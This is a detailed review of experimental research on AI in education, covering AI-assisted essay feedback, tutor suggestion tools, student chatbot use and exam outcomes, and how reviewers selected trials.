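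The assistants reversed about 11% of the AI's decisions. Roughly half of their comments started as AI suggestions and another fifth as old comments, and they edited about 18% of the suggestions they used. Some of the AI's faults may be predictable. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026), a study of 1,349 AI-written comments and edits by 117 teachers, found that software could predict fairly well from the AI's text alone which comments teachers would revise.

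A vague rubric makes the tool much less useful. An assistant who had taken the course knew what "perform a thorough welfare analysis" meant, but the tool needed a list of what to look for. On first drafts, assistants reversed nearly five of the tool's decisions per essay in the first assignment and fewer than one in the second, which had a clearer rubric. A teacher who wants similar results would have to spend time writing a clear rubric, which marking times don't include.

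### More comments and better second drafts

Lu and colleagues tested FeedbackWriter in early 2025 with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. They randomly assigned each assistant and their section of the class to have the first assignment marked with or without AI suggestions, then swapped the groups for the second. Assistants working without AI had the same rubric and old comments as those working with it.

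| | With AI suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per first draft, assignment 1 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Comments per first draft, assignment 2 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Words of feedback per essay | 286 | 157 |
| Share of criticism and advice that students could act on | 89% | 76% |
| Share of feedback with a supportive tone | 97% | 81% |
| Average score, first draft | 47% | 50% |
| Average score, final draft | 69% | 67% |

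The assistants wrote nearly twice as much without taking longer, but they identified only slightly more problems (4.1 per essay compared with 3.6). They probably used much of the extra text to say more about the same points. Another AI model rated the quality of the comments, and its ratings closely matched those of two researchers on a sample of 100.

Lu and colleagues estimate that AI suggestions raised final scores by about five percentage points, or roughly two more rubric items, after adjusting for differences in the first drafts. They report this as an effect of 0.5 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. That seems high, because final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points. Five points is therefore about 0.3 SD, which would move the student to a little above the 60th percentile. The researchers presumably divided by a smaller spread,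 such as the variation left after their model accounted for other differences.

A bigger worry is that GPT-4o also scored the essays. If the model gives too much weight to a particular phrase, it will suggest that the student add the phrase and then give the revised essay a higher score for including it. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 85% of the model's decisions, which is reassuring about its general accuracy. But to rule out this problem, people who don't know which students had AI-assisted feedback would need to score both groups' essays.

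AI tools can also give too much feedback. In *Generative AI in K-12 Education* (2025), a study of an AI writing tool called CyberScholar, pupils complained that its comments were long and repetitive, and a teacher said they were "overwhelmed by the amount of feedback". Experts' ratings may not reveal this problem. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues examined more than 20,000 drafts by learners of English and found that experienced teachers' ratings of AI comments had little in common with the students' own.

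### When feedback is optional

Many markers give a score without commenting. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI drafts would lead markers to comment more often, in a trial with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students in a machine-learning course at a private American university.

An assistant marked each answer, then clicked a button. For about half of the answers, chosen at random, the button brought up an AI-written comment that she could send, edit or ignore. The researchers put marking first so that assistants would judge the answer for themselves.

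Assistants commented on 32.5% of answers when they had a draft and 21.7% when they did not. The increase was larger for answers with mistakes, from 65% to 84%. Comments were also longer when assistants had a draft, averaging about 200 characters compared with 115.

Three course experts compared 105 pairs of comments on answers with the same mark, without knowing which had been written with an AI draft. They preferred the AI-assisted comment in 62% of pairs, usually because it was more specific, and the other in 4%. Most of these preferences were mild. Students rated both kinds about equally useful.

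Walker and colleagues' conclusion that this feedback took no extra time holds for the economics trial. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that when assistants had a draft, they spent about 10.6 seconds longer on each answer after marking it, which would add almost 18 minutes for 100 answers.

The true increase may be smaller. Comments written without a draft took an average of eight seconds, and few people can type 115 characters that quickly. Assistants had probably written some of them while marking, before the timer started, or pasted in saved text. Even so, the trial provides no evidence that AI drafts save time.

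Assistants also commented on fewer answers as the semester went on, even when they had AI drafts. Between the first and last assignments, the share with comments fell from 50% to 21% with drafts and from 40% to 8% without them. One assistant stopped reading the drafts towards the end of term because they had too much else to do. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that they compared AI drafts only with no drafts, so a simple reminder or standard comments might have worked too.

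### What 11 assistants can show

The two trials covered more than 4,000 essays and answers, so it is fairly certain that AI changed how the assistants taking part gave feedback. But there were only 22 assistants, so it is much less certain how other people would use AI.

A statistically significant average increase can come from only a few assistants. If AI drafts raised the share of answers with comments by 55 percentage points for two assistants and had no effect on the other nine, the average increase would be ten points, which would be statistically significant with thousands of answers. The real effect in the machine-learning course was probably more even, since the share rose by 12 points among graduate assistants and nine among undergraduates.

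In both trials, every assistant worked with and without AI. This is a strength, because a generous marker contributed to both sides of the comparison. The economics trial is weaker in one way, because the researchers randomised 11 sections rather than individual students. A section with an unusually good discussion group could have affected the results, although the two groups had similar exam scores beforehand.

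The assistants also differed from most schoolteachers. Those in economics had all earned top grades in the course and spent a semester learning to give feedback. They marked short, predictable assignments against a detailed rubric. A teacher marking 30 essays about a novel, by children she has taught all year, may find AI suggestions less useful or harder to check.

### Why a better draft may not mean more learning

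The day after the final drafts were due, Lu and colleagues offered students an optional test on the same economics material. Students who had received AI-assisted feedback averaged 59%, compared with 56% for the others.

This apparent small gain probably comes from who took which test. Scores were about 35 points lower on the second test than on the first, and students without AI-assisted feedback made up a larger share of those who took the second. That imbalance alone would produce a gap of about three points. After accounting for it and other differences, the researchers estimated that AI-assisted feedback lowered scores by 0.7 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

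The analysis compares students whose final drafts were equally good, so it would miss anything AI-assisted feedback taught students by helping them write a better draft. That benefit was probably tiny, though. Each extra point on the final draft went with only 0.09 more points on the test, so a draft that was five points better would predict a test score less than half a point higher.

An essay can improve without the student learning much. For example, a student who has written only about how a tax affects consumers is asked in a comment who else bears the burden. She adds a sentence about producers, and her essay now meets that item on the rubric. But she can't answer a question about a different tax unless she understands why producers can't pass the whole cost on to their customers.

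Lu and colleagues suggest that students had too little practice, since a revision usually gives them only one chance to work on each idea. Several assignments on the same ideas might produce a measurable gain, but the trial did not test this.

In *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics* (2026), another study of CyberScholar, some teachers feared that very specific suggestions would leave pupils with less to work out for themselves. FeedbackWriter is designed to avoid this by asking questions, and its comments scored higher for encouraging independent learning. But this did not lead to higher test scores, so comments with the qualities experts recommend may not teach students more than ordinary ones.

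### AI feedback compared with human feedback

A school could save much more time by sending AI comments straight to students. According to Walker and colleagues, Meyer and colleagues tested this with 391 German students in grades 10 and 11 who were writing essays in English. Some received comments from teachers and others from GPT-4, either immediately or after the same delay as the teachers' comments. The groups did not differ significantly in the quality of their revisions or later writing. Students found immediate AI comments more useful and motivating, but they did not spend longer revising or change more of their text.

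Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions*, recruited American college students online for a one-hour lesson on using words and pictures in teaching materials. One group got personal comments from GPT-5, with a relevant slide and optional narration. The other got comments educators had written in advance. The 197 students learned about the same amount with either kind, and rated the AI's comments clearer and more motivating.

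The "educator feedback" in the paper's title consisted of prewritten comments, and no educator read the students' answers during the experiment. A teacher who responded to each student's work might have done better. The result is still useful for online courses, where prewritten comments are often the realistic alternative.

Students' trust in AI comments may depend on the tool. *SlideItRight* (Zhao, Cao and Chen, 2025), an earlier experiment with 91 people, found that participants trusted AI comments less than human ones. In the newer study, participants trusted the two similarly.

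Smaller studies don't all favour AI. One randomly assigned 70 graduate students to receive essay comments from a teacher or from AI. Its title, *Generative AI offers more but students revise less*, summarises the result.

The largest trial suggests that adding a human to AI feedback doesn't always help. This study by Ferman and colleagues, listed by Walker and colleagues, included about 19,000 students in 178 Brazilian public schools and ran for a school year before ChatGPT existed. Students who got automated comments on their essays scored higher on essays than students who got none. Adding human graders did not raise scores further, though students thought the feedback was better.

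### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equally good"

Suppose 30 students get comments from a teacher and 30 get them from AI. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, the AI group averages one point higher. With groups this small, the margin of error is about five points either way, so the AI comments could be anywhere from four points worse to six points better. The researchers would correctly report no significant difference. Small or careless studies are more likely to get this result, so it doesn't prove that the two kinds of comments are equally good.

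To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers first have to decide how large a difference would matter. If they choose two points, the whole range of plausible differences must fall within two points in either direction. A trial would need about 200 students in each group to show this, even if the two averages were identical.

Meyer and colleagues' trial had 391 students in three groups. If the groups were about the same size, the margin of error would be roughly 0.2 SD, although adjusting for students' earlier writing could reduce it. The trial is good evidence that AI comments were not much worse than teachers', but it could have missed a difference of 0.1 SD, which may matter if students get AI comments on every essay for years.

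Zhao and colleagues make the stronger claim that the learning gains were statistically equivalent, as do Walker and colleagues. How much this means depends on how large a difference the researchers were willing to ignore. With about 100 students in each group, it would be hard to rule out differences smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, unless pre-lesson scores made the estimate much more precise.

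The students' ratings in the machine-learning course are a better example of a result that shows similarity. AI-assisted comments scored 0.01 points lower on a five-point scale, with a plausible range from 0.13 lower to 0.12 higher. Any real difference in how useful students found the comments they rated was therefore probably small.

### Summaries of students' progress

Walker and colleagues describe a trial that Lim and colleagues ran with 874 American teachers who used ASSISTments. Some saw the platform's standard reports, and others could also request AI summaries of them. Over eight weeks, students started and completed more assignments if their teachers could request the summaries, but their scores did not improve significantly.

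It is unclear why students did more work, because the summaries had no significant effect on what teachers did on the platform. Teachers may have acted in ways the software could not record, such as reminding a student in class to finish her homework.

The result for scores is also hard to interpret, because the average can change when more students finish their work. Suppose 20 students in a class finish an assignment and average 75%. After a reminder, five weaker students finish it too and average 60%. The class average falls to 72%, even though nobody has done worse and five students have had extra practice. Lim and colleagues also used a value-added measure, which usually adjusts for students' earlier results, and it did not improve significantly either. Eight weeks may have been too short for the extra work to make a difference, or the assignments may not have taught students much.

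An older trial in South Korea had a better result. Kim and colleagues gave home tutors weekly AI reports on their students for 12 weeks, and the students' academic performance improved, according to Walker and colleagues. The 234 tutors had 2,220 students, an average of fewer than ten each, so they could act on a report about each student more easily than a teacher with several classes could. Some tutors benefited less because they found the technology overwhelming.

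Summaries also have to be accurate. They are meant to save teachers from reading the original work, so a clear summary with a mistake in it could lead a teacher to help the wrong student. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes a pilot in which teachers checked more than 140 summaries of students' conversations with a chatbot. The teachers found 90% of the summaries easy to understand but judged only about two-thirds of them accurate.

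### Live suggestions for tutors

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool for tutors who taught maths by text chat. The tutors' students were in grades 3 to 6 in a school district in the southern United States and had scored below grade level the year before.

When a child makes a mistake, the tutor can click a button. The tool removes names from the conversation and sends the ten latest messages to GPT-4, which suggests three replies. Each uses a different strategy, such as giving a hint or asking a simpler question. The tutor can edit a reply, ask for another or choose a different strategy. The researchers designed the tool using recordings of experienced teachers explaining how they would respond to mistakes. A tutor might ask the child to explain how she got her answer, for example, instead of writing "Please recheck your answer".

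The researchers randomly assigned tutors to have the tool or work as usual for about seven weeks in spring 2024. Walker and colleagues list 900 tutors and 1,800 students, but the revised paper analyses 783 tutors and 1,013 students. The 900 include tutors who never taught these students after the tool's launch.

Students passed the end-of-session quiz 66% of the time when their tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor did not, a difference of 4 percentage points with a plausible range of about 1 to 7. Walker and colleagues give a range of 4 to 14 points, but the 14 is an estimate of the effect in sessions where tutors actually used the tool. The ratio of 4 to 14 implies that tutors used it in just under a third of sessions.

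The tool helped most when tutors had low ratings from the company, which observes a sample of their sessions. It raised the pass rate from 56% to 65% for these tutors' students, and from 61% to 68% for students of the least experienced tutors. With the tool, the students of these tutors did at least as well as the students of the best tutors without it.

Tutors' messages changed only slightly. Tutors with the tool were about 10% more likely to ask students to explain their thinking, but such questions were rare to begin with, at about 3% of messages, so the increase amounts to roughly one more in every 300 messages. Tutors with the tool also gave less generic praise. The trial can't show that these changes caused the improvement, though one good question just after a mistake may be enough to help a child pass a quiz.

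The researchers had planned to use an end-of-year maths test as their main outcome instead of the quiz, but they found no significant gain on it. The trial was badly suited to finding one, because students often changed tutors between sessions and most had some tutors with the tool and some without. The researchers disclosed the change of outcome, and the quiz matters because students must pass it to move on to the next lesson. But it tests what students have just been taught, so it gives little evidence of what they will remember at the end of the year.

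Wang and colleagues roughly estimated the effect of using the tool for a full year. Over 30 sessions, a gain of four percentage points would mean 1.2 more quizzes passed. Each extra quiz passed was associated with a year-end test score 0.02 SD higher, so the total gain would be 0.024 SD, which would move a child from the 50th to about the 51st percentile. Even this may be too high, because children who are learning quickly for other reasons will also pass more quizzes. But the tool cost only about $20 per tutor per year, so it could be worth buying for a small gain.

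*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and the maths platform Eedi, tested a larger role for AI. An AI model wrote the messages to pupils, and human tutors checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved 76% of the messages with no more than a character or two changed. The 165 British pupils did at least as well with the supervised AI as with human tutors, but a trial this small could have missed a moderate difference.

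The strongest results so far come from tools that help human tutors, according to *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, an article about a Stanford research brief. At least for Tutor CoPilot, those results come from quizzes that students took in the same session as the tutoring.

Walker and colleagues list a trial by Demszky and colleagues of 369 American maths and science teachers, some of whom received automated feedback on their lessons. The teachers who received it asked 20% more questions that explored students' thinking than those who did not, but their students did not noticeably talk or reason more.

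### Why weaker tutors gained and weaker teachers did not

Tutor CoPilot helped the students of lower-rated tutors most, whereas in Türkiye the students of lower-performing teachers did worse when the teacher had an AI tool. The kind of help the tools gave may explain the difference. A tutor gets a sentence or two about a mistake already on her screen, so she can judge the suggestion in a few seconds and soon see from the child's reply whether it worked. A teacher who asks for a worksheet the night before a lesson has to check every question and imagine how 25 students will respond.

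The instructions behind the tools may matter too, since Tutor CoPilot offered strategies from experienced teachers that a new tutor might not have known.

These explanations are plausible, but the trials differed in many other ways. One involved young children learning maths one to one by text chat, and the other older students in ordinary classes across several subjects. "Weaker" also meant different things, because the tutoring company rated how its tutors taught, while the Turkish researchers used students' earlier marks. The results conflict less than they seem to, since neither trial found a significant average effect on a broad test of what students knew.

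No study has isolated how the effects of short AI prompts during teaching differ from those of finished materials made beforehand. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning similar teachers to one kind of help or the other, using the same AI model for both groups, and giving all their students the same unaided test.

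## Trials in which students used AI themselves

Students can get much better marks while using AI and still learn less than classmates who worked without it. Results on unaided tests vary widely. The trial of Google's Gemini in Sierra Leone found a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation. In Türkiye, students who practised with a plain chatbot scored about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than those who practised without one. In a trial of almost 7,000 American students, an AI tutor made no clear difference overall.

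Several results fit the popular explanation that AI helps students when it explains things to them and harms them when it does their work. But some of the most direct evidence for this explanation comes from comparisons that were not randomised, and a few randomised trials are hard to reconcile with it.

### Better marks in practice, worse marks in the exam

The Turkish trial is the clearest example of how practice marks and exam marks can move in opposite directions. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes four 90-minute maths sessions in about 50 classes at one high school in autumn 2023. The paper is an early version of *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each session the teacher went over a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam question closely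 resembled one of the practice problems.

The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three ways of practising. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints and withhold the full solution. Teachers also gave GPT Tutor the correct answer to each problem, common mistakes and advice on responding to them.

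| Average mark | Textbook and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI if the class had it | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam, without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

Students with GPT Base, the plain chatbot, did 48% better than the comparison group during practice but 17% worse in the exam. Because the average exam mark was low, that 17% is about five points out of 100. The plausible range is about one to ten points, so the trial is better evidence that the chatbot did harm than of how much harm it did.

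In one practice problem, students had to find the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student with GPT Base could type "What is the answer?", the most common message in that group, and copy the reply. Her practice mark would then depend mostly on the chatbot. In the exam, she would get a similar problem and have to know for herself that parallel lines have the same slope. GPT Tutor's instructions for this problem were to start by asking students what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

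Many students seem to have copied the chatbot's answers without reading them closely. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Students got lower practice marks on problems where it often used the wrong method. But there was no sign that they did worse on the matching exam questions, as they might have if they had learned the wrong method. Current models would get nearly all of these problems right, which would raise practice marks further without helping students who only copy.

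Students with GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Both chatbots narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice but not in the exam, so a teacher who relied on practice marks would have had trouble seeing who needed help.

GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm, and its users got more than twice the comparison group's marks during practice sessions, but it didn't raise exam marks. GPT Tutor withheld answers and had the teachers' correct solutions, but the researchers didn't test these features separately, so the trial can't show which of them mattered.

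Smaller trials have found a similar split. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which Barcaui asked 85 Brazilian business students to prepare a presentation. Students with ChatGPT reported taking 3.2 hours and those without it 5.8, but the ChatGPT group scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Their shorter time with the material may be enough to explain the lower scores.

### Trials that found gains

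Students can learn from AI that doesn't hold back answers. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a randomised trial of ordinary chatbots with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The college also paid for the study. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. One group could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open on the screen. The other could use the web and a set reading, but no AI.

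All the students then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. Those who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The difference was 0.27 SD, or about a third of a question per student. On another unaided test a week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead, about three-quarters of the original gain.

Contractor and Reyes think the students learned more partly because of how they spent their time. Both groups worked for about the same time, but students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more. Some of the gain on the first test may come from cheating, since students who had been allowed AI broke the test's rules more often. The researchers calculate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

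The trial in Sierra Leone is closer to ordinary schooling. It covered 48 maths classes in grades 7 and 8, and the teachers were in charge throughout. Students worked in pairs with Gemini's Guided Learning feature, using starter prompts and goals the teacher had set, and the class discussed the work. The gain of 0.258 SD came from all of these elements combined, and clear goals, pair work and discussion might have improved on the usual lesson even without Gemini.

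Google itself ran the trial, with an organisation called Fab AI, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. But Contractor and Reyes note in their survey of other trials that 1,763 students enrolled but only 1,423 were in the analysis. Losing almost one student in five could have distorted the result.

In both trials, stronger students tended to gain more. In Sierra Leone, they had higher maths scores beforehand, and at Middlebury, they had better grades and admission test scores. If that pattern holds elsewhere, AI could raise average scores and widen the gaps between students.

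The two studies of Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing program, followed larger numbers of American students but did not assign them at random. In the first, users did better on Tennessee's state test and two other assessments. The second compared 2,771 sixth-graders in 13 schools. Coursemojo users scored 10.5 points higher on the Texas state reading test and were more likely to pass, but they did no better on MAP, a test that many American schools use to track progress. A large general improvement in reading should have raised scores on both tests. The program may have taught skills that count for more on the state test, or the groups may have differed before the study began.

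### A large trial that found little

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested what an AI tutor adds to a good website for practising maths. In late March 2026, 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, spent one maths lesson on NUMI, a site the researchers had built for the trial with money from research foundations and public funding councils. All the students had the same videos and exercises. The site randomly gave some an AI tutor, while the others saw a worked solution whenever they made a mistake.

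The tutor was designed to make students think. If students asked for help getting started, it offered two possible first steps, one based on a common misconception, and they had to choose one. If they made a mistake, it took them through the solution one step at a time.

This worked as intended during the lesson. The researchers required half of the students, also chosen at random, to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Among these students, those with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. But they took almost three minutes longer to get back to a correct answer and completed fewer questions in the lesson.

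A week later the students took a test with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic they hadn't. The AI tutor had no clear effect overall. The best result was on one question from the practised topic, among students who had to get three answers right in a row. In that group, 40.2% of students with AI got the question right, compared with 37.0% of those without. If the tutor made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15.

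AI seemed to work better with the three-in-a-row rule than without it. When the rule applied, students with AI scored about two points higher on the practised topic than students without AI. When it didn't, they scored about two points lower. Neither gap is convincing by itself, but the difference between them is statistically significant. It was no longer significant when the researchers subtracted scores on the unpractised topic, which would have removed any general difference in ability between the groups.

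The trial gave the tutor little chance to raise scores, because one lesson of practice taught students so little. Students with neither AI nor the rule scored 39% on the topic they had practised and 34% on the one they hadn't, so the tutor would have had to double the lesson's effect to add another five points. The website was also slow for the first few days, which probably held back the AI group more because the tutor required more back-and-forth. A term of regular use could produce better or worse results.

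The three-in-a-row rule also produced gains in practice that did not last. Among students without AI, it raised the share who got three correct answers in a row on the first exercise from 30% to 58%, but their scores a week later were no better.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial in which Jing Liu of the University of Maryland randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the university's own AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. Students whose professors added it were less engaged and got lower grades than students in the same courses without it.

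### What changed on a maths website after ChatGPT

Trials show what happens when researchers give students an AI tool, but not how students use AI unsupervised. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues looked for signs of unsupervised use in ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths practice and testing website that American schools and colleges use.

Researchers compared the time students spent on two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but this was much harder with problems that require reading a graph and moving points on the screen. If students were using AI to skip the work, they should have started to spend less time on word problems but not on graph problems. This happened in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Relative to time on graph problems, time on word problems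 fell by 31% among high-school students, 27% among college students and 9% among middle-school students, with no detectable change in grade 5.

The researchers then looked at a placement test that ALEKS runs for colleges. Students who took it at home also sped up on word problems, but supervised students did not. This makes it unlikely that students had simply become quicker at word problems.

The evidence about learning is weaker. On supervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% compared with graph problems. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so if students had been getting 60% of word problems right, a fall of this size would take them to about 53%. This estimate comes from 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The 3.2 million records often used to describe the study measured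 time, not learning.

On unsupervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI is the only likely explanation for scores falling on supervised tests while rising on unsupervised ones. AI use is the obvious explanation for the rise, but the fall could have a separate cause. The test records begin in 2020, so many of the later students had spent part of high school in the pandemic. If that disruption harmed their reading of word problems more than their reading of graphs, supervised scores would have fallen even if nobody had used AI for homework.

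The researchers did not observe anyone using AI, and the practice and test records came from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The study is good evidence that many older students changed how they worked after ChatGPT appeared, and suggestive evidence that they learned less as a result.

### Tutors that students hardly used

Copying from AI is one problem. Schools that buy an AI tutor designed to prevent copying may find that students ignore it.

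Researchers at Stanford tested whether human helpers would get young children to spend more time with an AI reading tutor. Even with helpers, children used it much less than recommended. The company behind the tutor recommended at least 30 minutes a week, and the two school districts aimed for an hour. According to Meltzer, children in one district's after-school programme averaged about two minutes a week alone and three with a helper. In the other district, where children were meant to use the tutor in class, they averaged about five minutes alone and almost ten with a helper.

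Reading scores were about the same with and without helpers. This result provides almost no evidence about whether the tutor works, because both groups had it and neither used it much. "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," said Carly Robinson, who led the study. The children who logged on were more likely to be doing well already.

Putting the tutor into compulsory lessons solves only part of the problem. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in one Tennessee county. The researchers randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khan Academy, a free practice website, in their daily remedial maths sessions. It came with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches students without giving answers. The other grades had their usual remedial sessions, which included small-group teaching and other maths software without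 an AI tutor.

Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes more each week, and their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. Although 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

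Oreopoulos and Low point out that the gains are about what other studies would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Those studies were not randomised, and this trial had no group that used Khan Academy alone, so Khanmigo may have added something, but there is no sign that it did. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, focuses on a larger gain of 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. That is a fair figure for a school that can keep students in the programme all year, but it is still the effect of the practice and the tutor together.

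Khan had earlier told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was a "non-event" for most students. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use Khanmigo as a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way". Khan Academy has since redesigned the site so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice.

Barshay describes better results from Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor that students can talk to aloud in several languages. Half of the 6,000 middle-school students who had it in an Arizona district solved at least two problems a week. Those students scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, equated this with three extra months of learning. But students who choose to do more maths, or whose teachers assign more of it, may well have improved anyway, and two problems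 a week is not much. Only 6% of the students used Goblins for half an hour a week.

### Does AI help when it explains and harm when it does the work?

Walker and colleagues propose this pattern cautiously, and say that neither kind of use has consistent effects.

The most direct evidence comes from the Middlebury trial. Contractor and Reyes read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and classed 49% of AI users as working with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and 32% as having it do the work, mainly by drafting the essay. Students who worked with it kept their gains on the knowledge test a week later. Those who had it do the work produced better essays while they had AI, but not when they had to write without it.

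This part of the study is exploratory, because students chose how to use ChatGPT. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or diligent, and might have remembered more anyway. The groups were also small. If half of the 211 students were allowed AI, about 35 of them mainly sought explanations and 23 mainly had it write for them. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite a study of programming students by Lehmann and colleagues that found a similar pattern, but that too was only a correlation.

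Randomized trials give the idea some support. In a one-hour trial that Walker and colleagues list, Blasco and Charisi gave 122 high-school students in Belgium and Spain a chatbot that either showed its reasoning step by step or gave only the solution. Students who saw the reasoning performed better. The Turkish trial also supports the idea, but less clearly than it seems to, because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbots, not the ways of using them. GPT Base, the plain chatbot, could explain a problem if a student asked, but most students who had it chose to ask for answers.

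Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, found evidence against having a chatbot hold back the answer for as long as possible. They recruited 199 American college students online and randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of comments from GPT-5 on 13 short tasks about using pictures in teaching materials. One group got the correct answer and an explanation as soon as they submitted an attempt. The other got encouragement and a hint first, and saw the answer only if they were still struggling.

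The students who got the answer straight away scored 11.2 out of 20 on the final test, compared with 10.4 for those who got hints first. The difference is statistically significant, at roughly a third of a standard deviation. Those who got hints felt more encouraged and more independent, but they reported more mental effort and more often submitted three or more answers to the same task. Cao and colleagues suspect that some were guessing until they got it right.

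This result is evidence against withholding answers, but not against explaining them, because the immediate answers always came with an explanation. Students given immediate answers who guessed right on a multiple-choice question still found out why the answer was correct, while students in the hints group who guessed right got praise and some advice for further study. The students given immediate answers may have learned more because they read more explanations.

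Every student in that experiment also had to attempt a task before seeing any comments, while students with GPT Base did not. This difference might explain why immediate answers helped in one trial and did harm in the other, but the trials that tested timing directly give little support for that explanation. Singh and colleagues had some of 97 graduate students write their own hints for fixing faulty programs before they could see an AI's, and those students did no better on the later test. Fischer and colleagues found that German university students who could use a chatbot from the start of a study session learned more than those who had to wait ten minutes.

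Teaching students how to use AI has also had inconsistent results. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in which 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. Those who used AI with a structured set of prompts scored 0.86 SD higher on an unaided test than those who had only lecture slides. Those who used AI as they liked scored about the same as the slides group. Because each group had only roughly 30 students, the true gain from structured prompts could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.3 SD. In another trial they describe, neither guided nor unrestricted AI made a significant difference on a 15-question exam, and students with AI attempted fewer practice questions.

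Good explanations from a chatbot may not be enough if students stop doing something more useful, such as taking notes. Kreijkes and colleagues asked 344 students aged 14 and 15 in England to study two texts by taking notes, using a chatbot, or doing both. They told the students to read actively and try to understand the texts, so the students weren't just using AI to get homework done. Even so, students who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. The students preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it had helped them more.

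To take notes, a student has to decide what matters and put it in her own words, and a chatbot's summary does both for her. At Middlebury, AI mostly saved students some of the work of writing an essay, which left them more time to read about the facts they were tested on. In Türkiye, it saved students from solving the kind of problem they would soon face in the exam. The work AI replaces may therefore matter as much as whether it gives explanations, although no trial has yet compared the two.

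## Why reviews of the research find little proof of learning gains

Reviews of these trials have produced two very different verdicts. Walker and colleagues concluded that learning gains from AI are inconsistent and that nobody has yet shown they last. But dozens of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into an average effect, report that AI helps students a great deal.

Reviews disagree mainly because they count different studies. The Stanford reviewers rejected most of the trials they found, while critics say the meta-analyses included unfair comparisons and outcomes that had little to do with learning. Even among the trials the Stanford reviewers accepted, many were so small that they could have missed a modest gain.

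### How the Stanford reviewers chose their studies

The reviewers draw on a collection of papers about AI in education, which their research group updates every month. It is growing fast. Fesler and colleagues counted only 28 suitable papers published by January 2023, and by the end of June 2026 the collection held 1,686. For the November edition, the reviewers narrowed down the new papers as follows:

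1. They started with 868 papers published between October 2025 and June 2026.
2. Of these, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments.
3. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash screened 185 of the 201. It scored each paper from one to three on eight features, such as whether the groups were alike at the start and whether the outcome measure was reliable. A single score of one was enough to reject a paper, and 81 passed.
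4. Researchers read those 81 and another 16 that had not gone through the screening, which makes 97.
5. They kept 32. When the first readers were unsure about a paper, two more researchers decided.

| | March 2026 edition | Added in November | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the collection | 818 | 868 | 1,686 |
| Papers kept | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| On student-facing tools | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| On educator-facing tools | 8 | 4 | 12 |

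The last two rows add up to 54 because both include the British trial of supervised AI tutoring and the Brazilian trial of automated essay comments.

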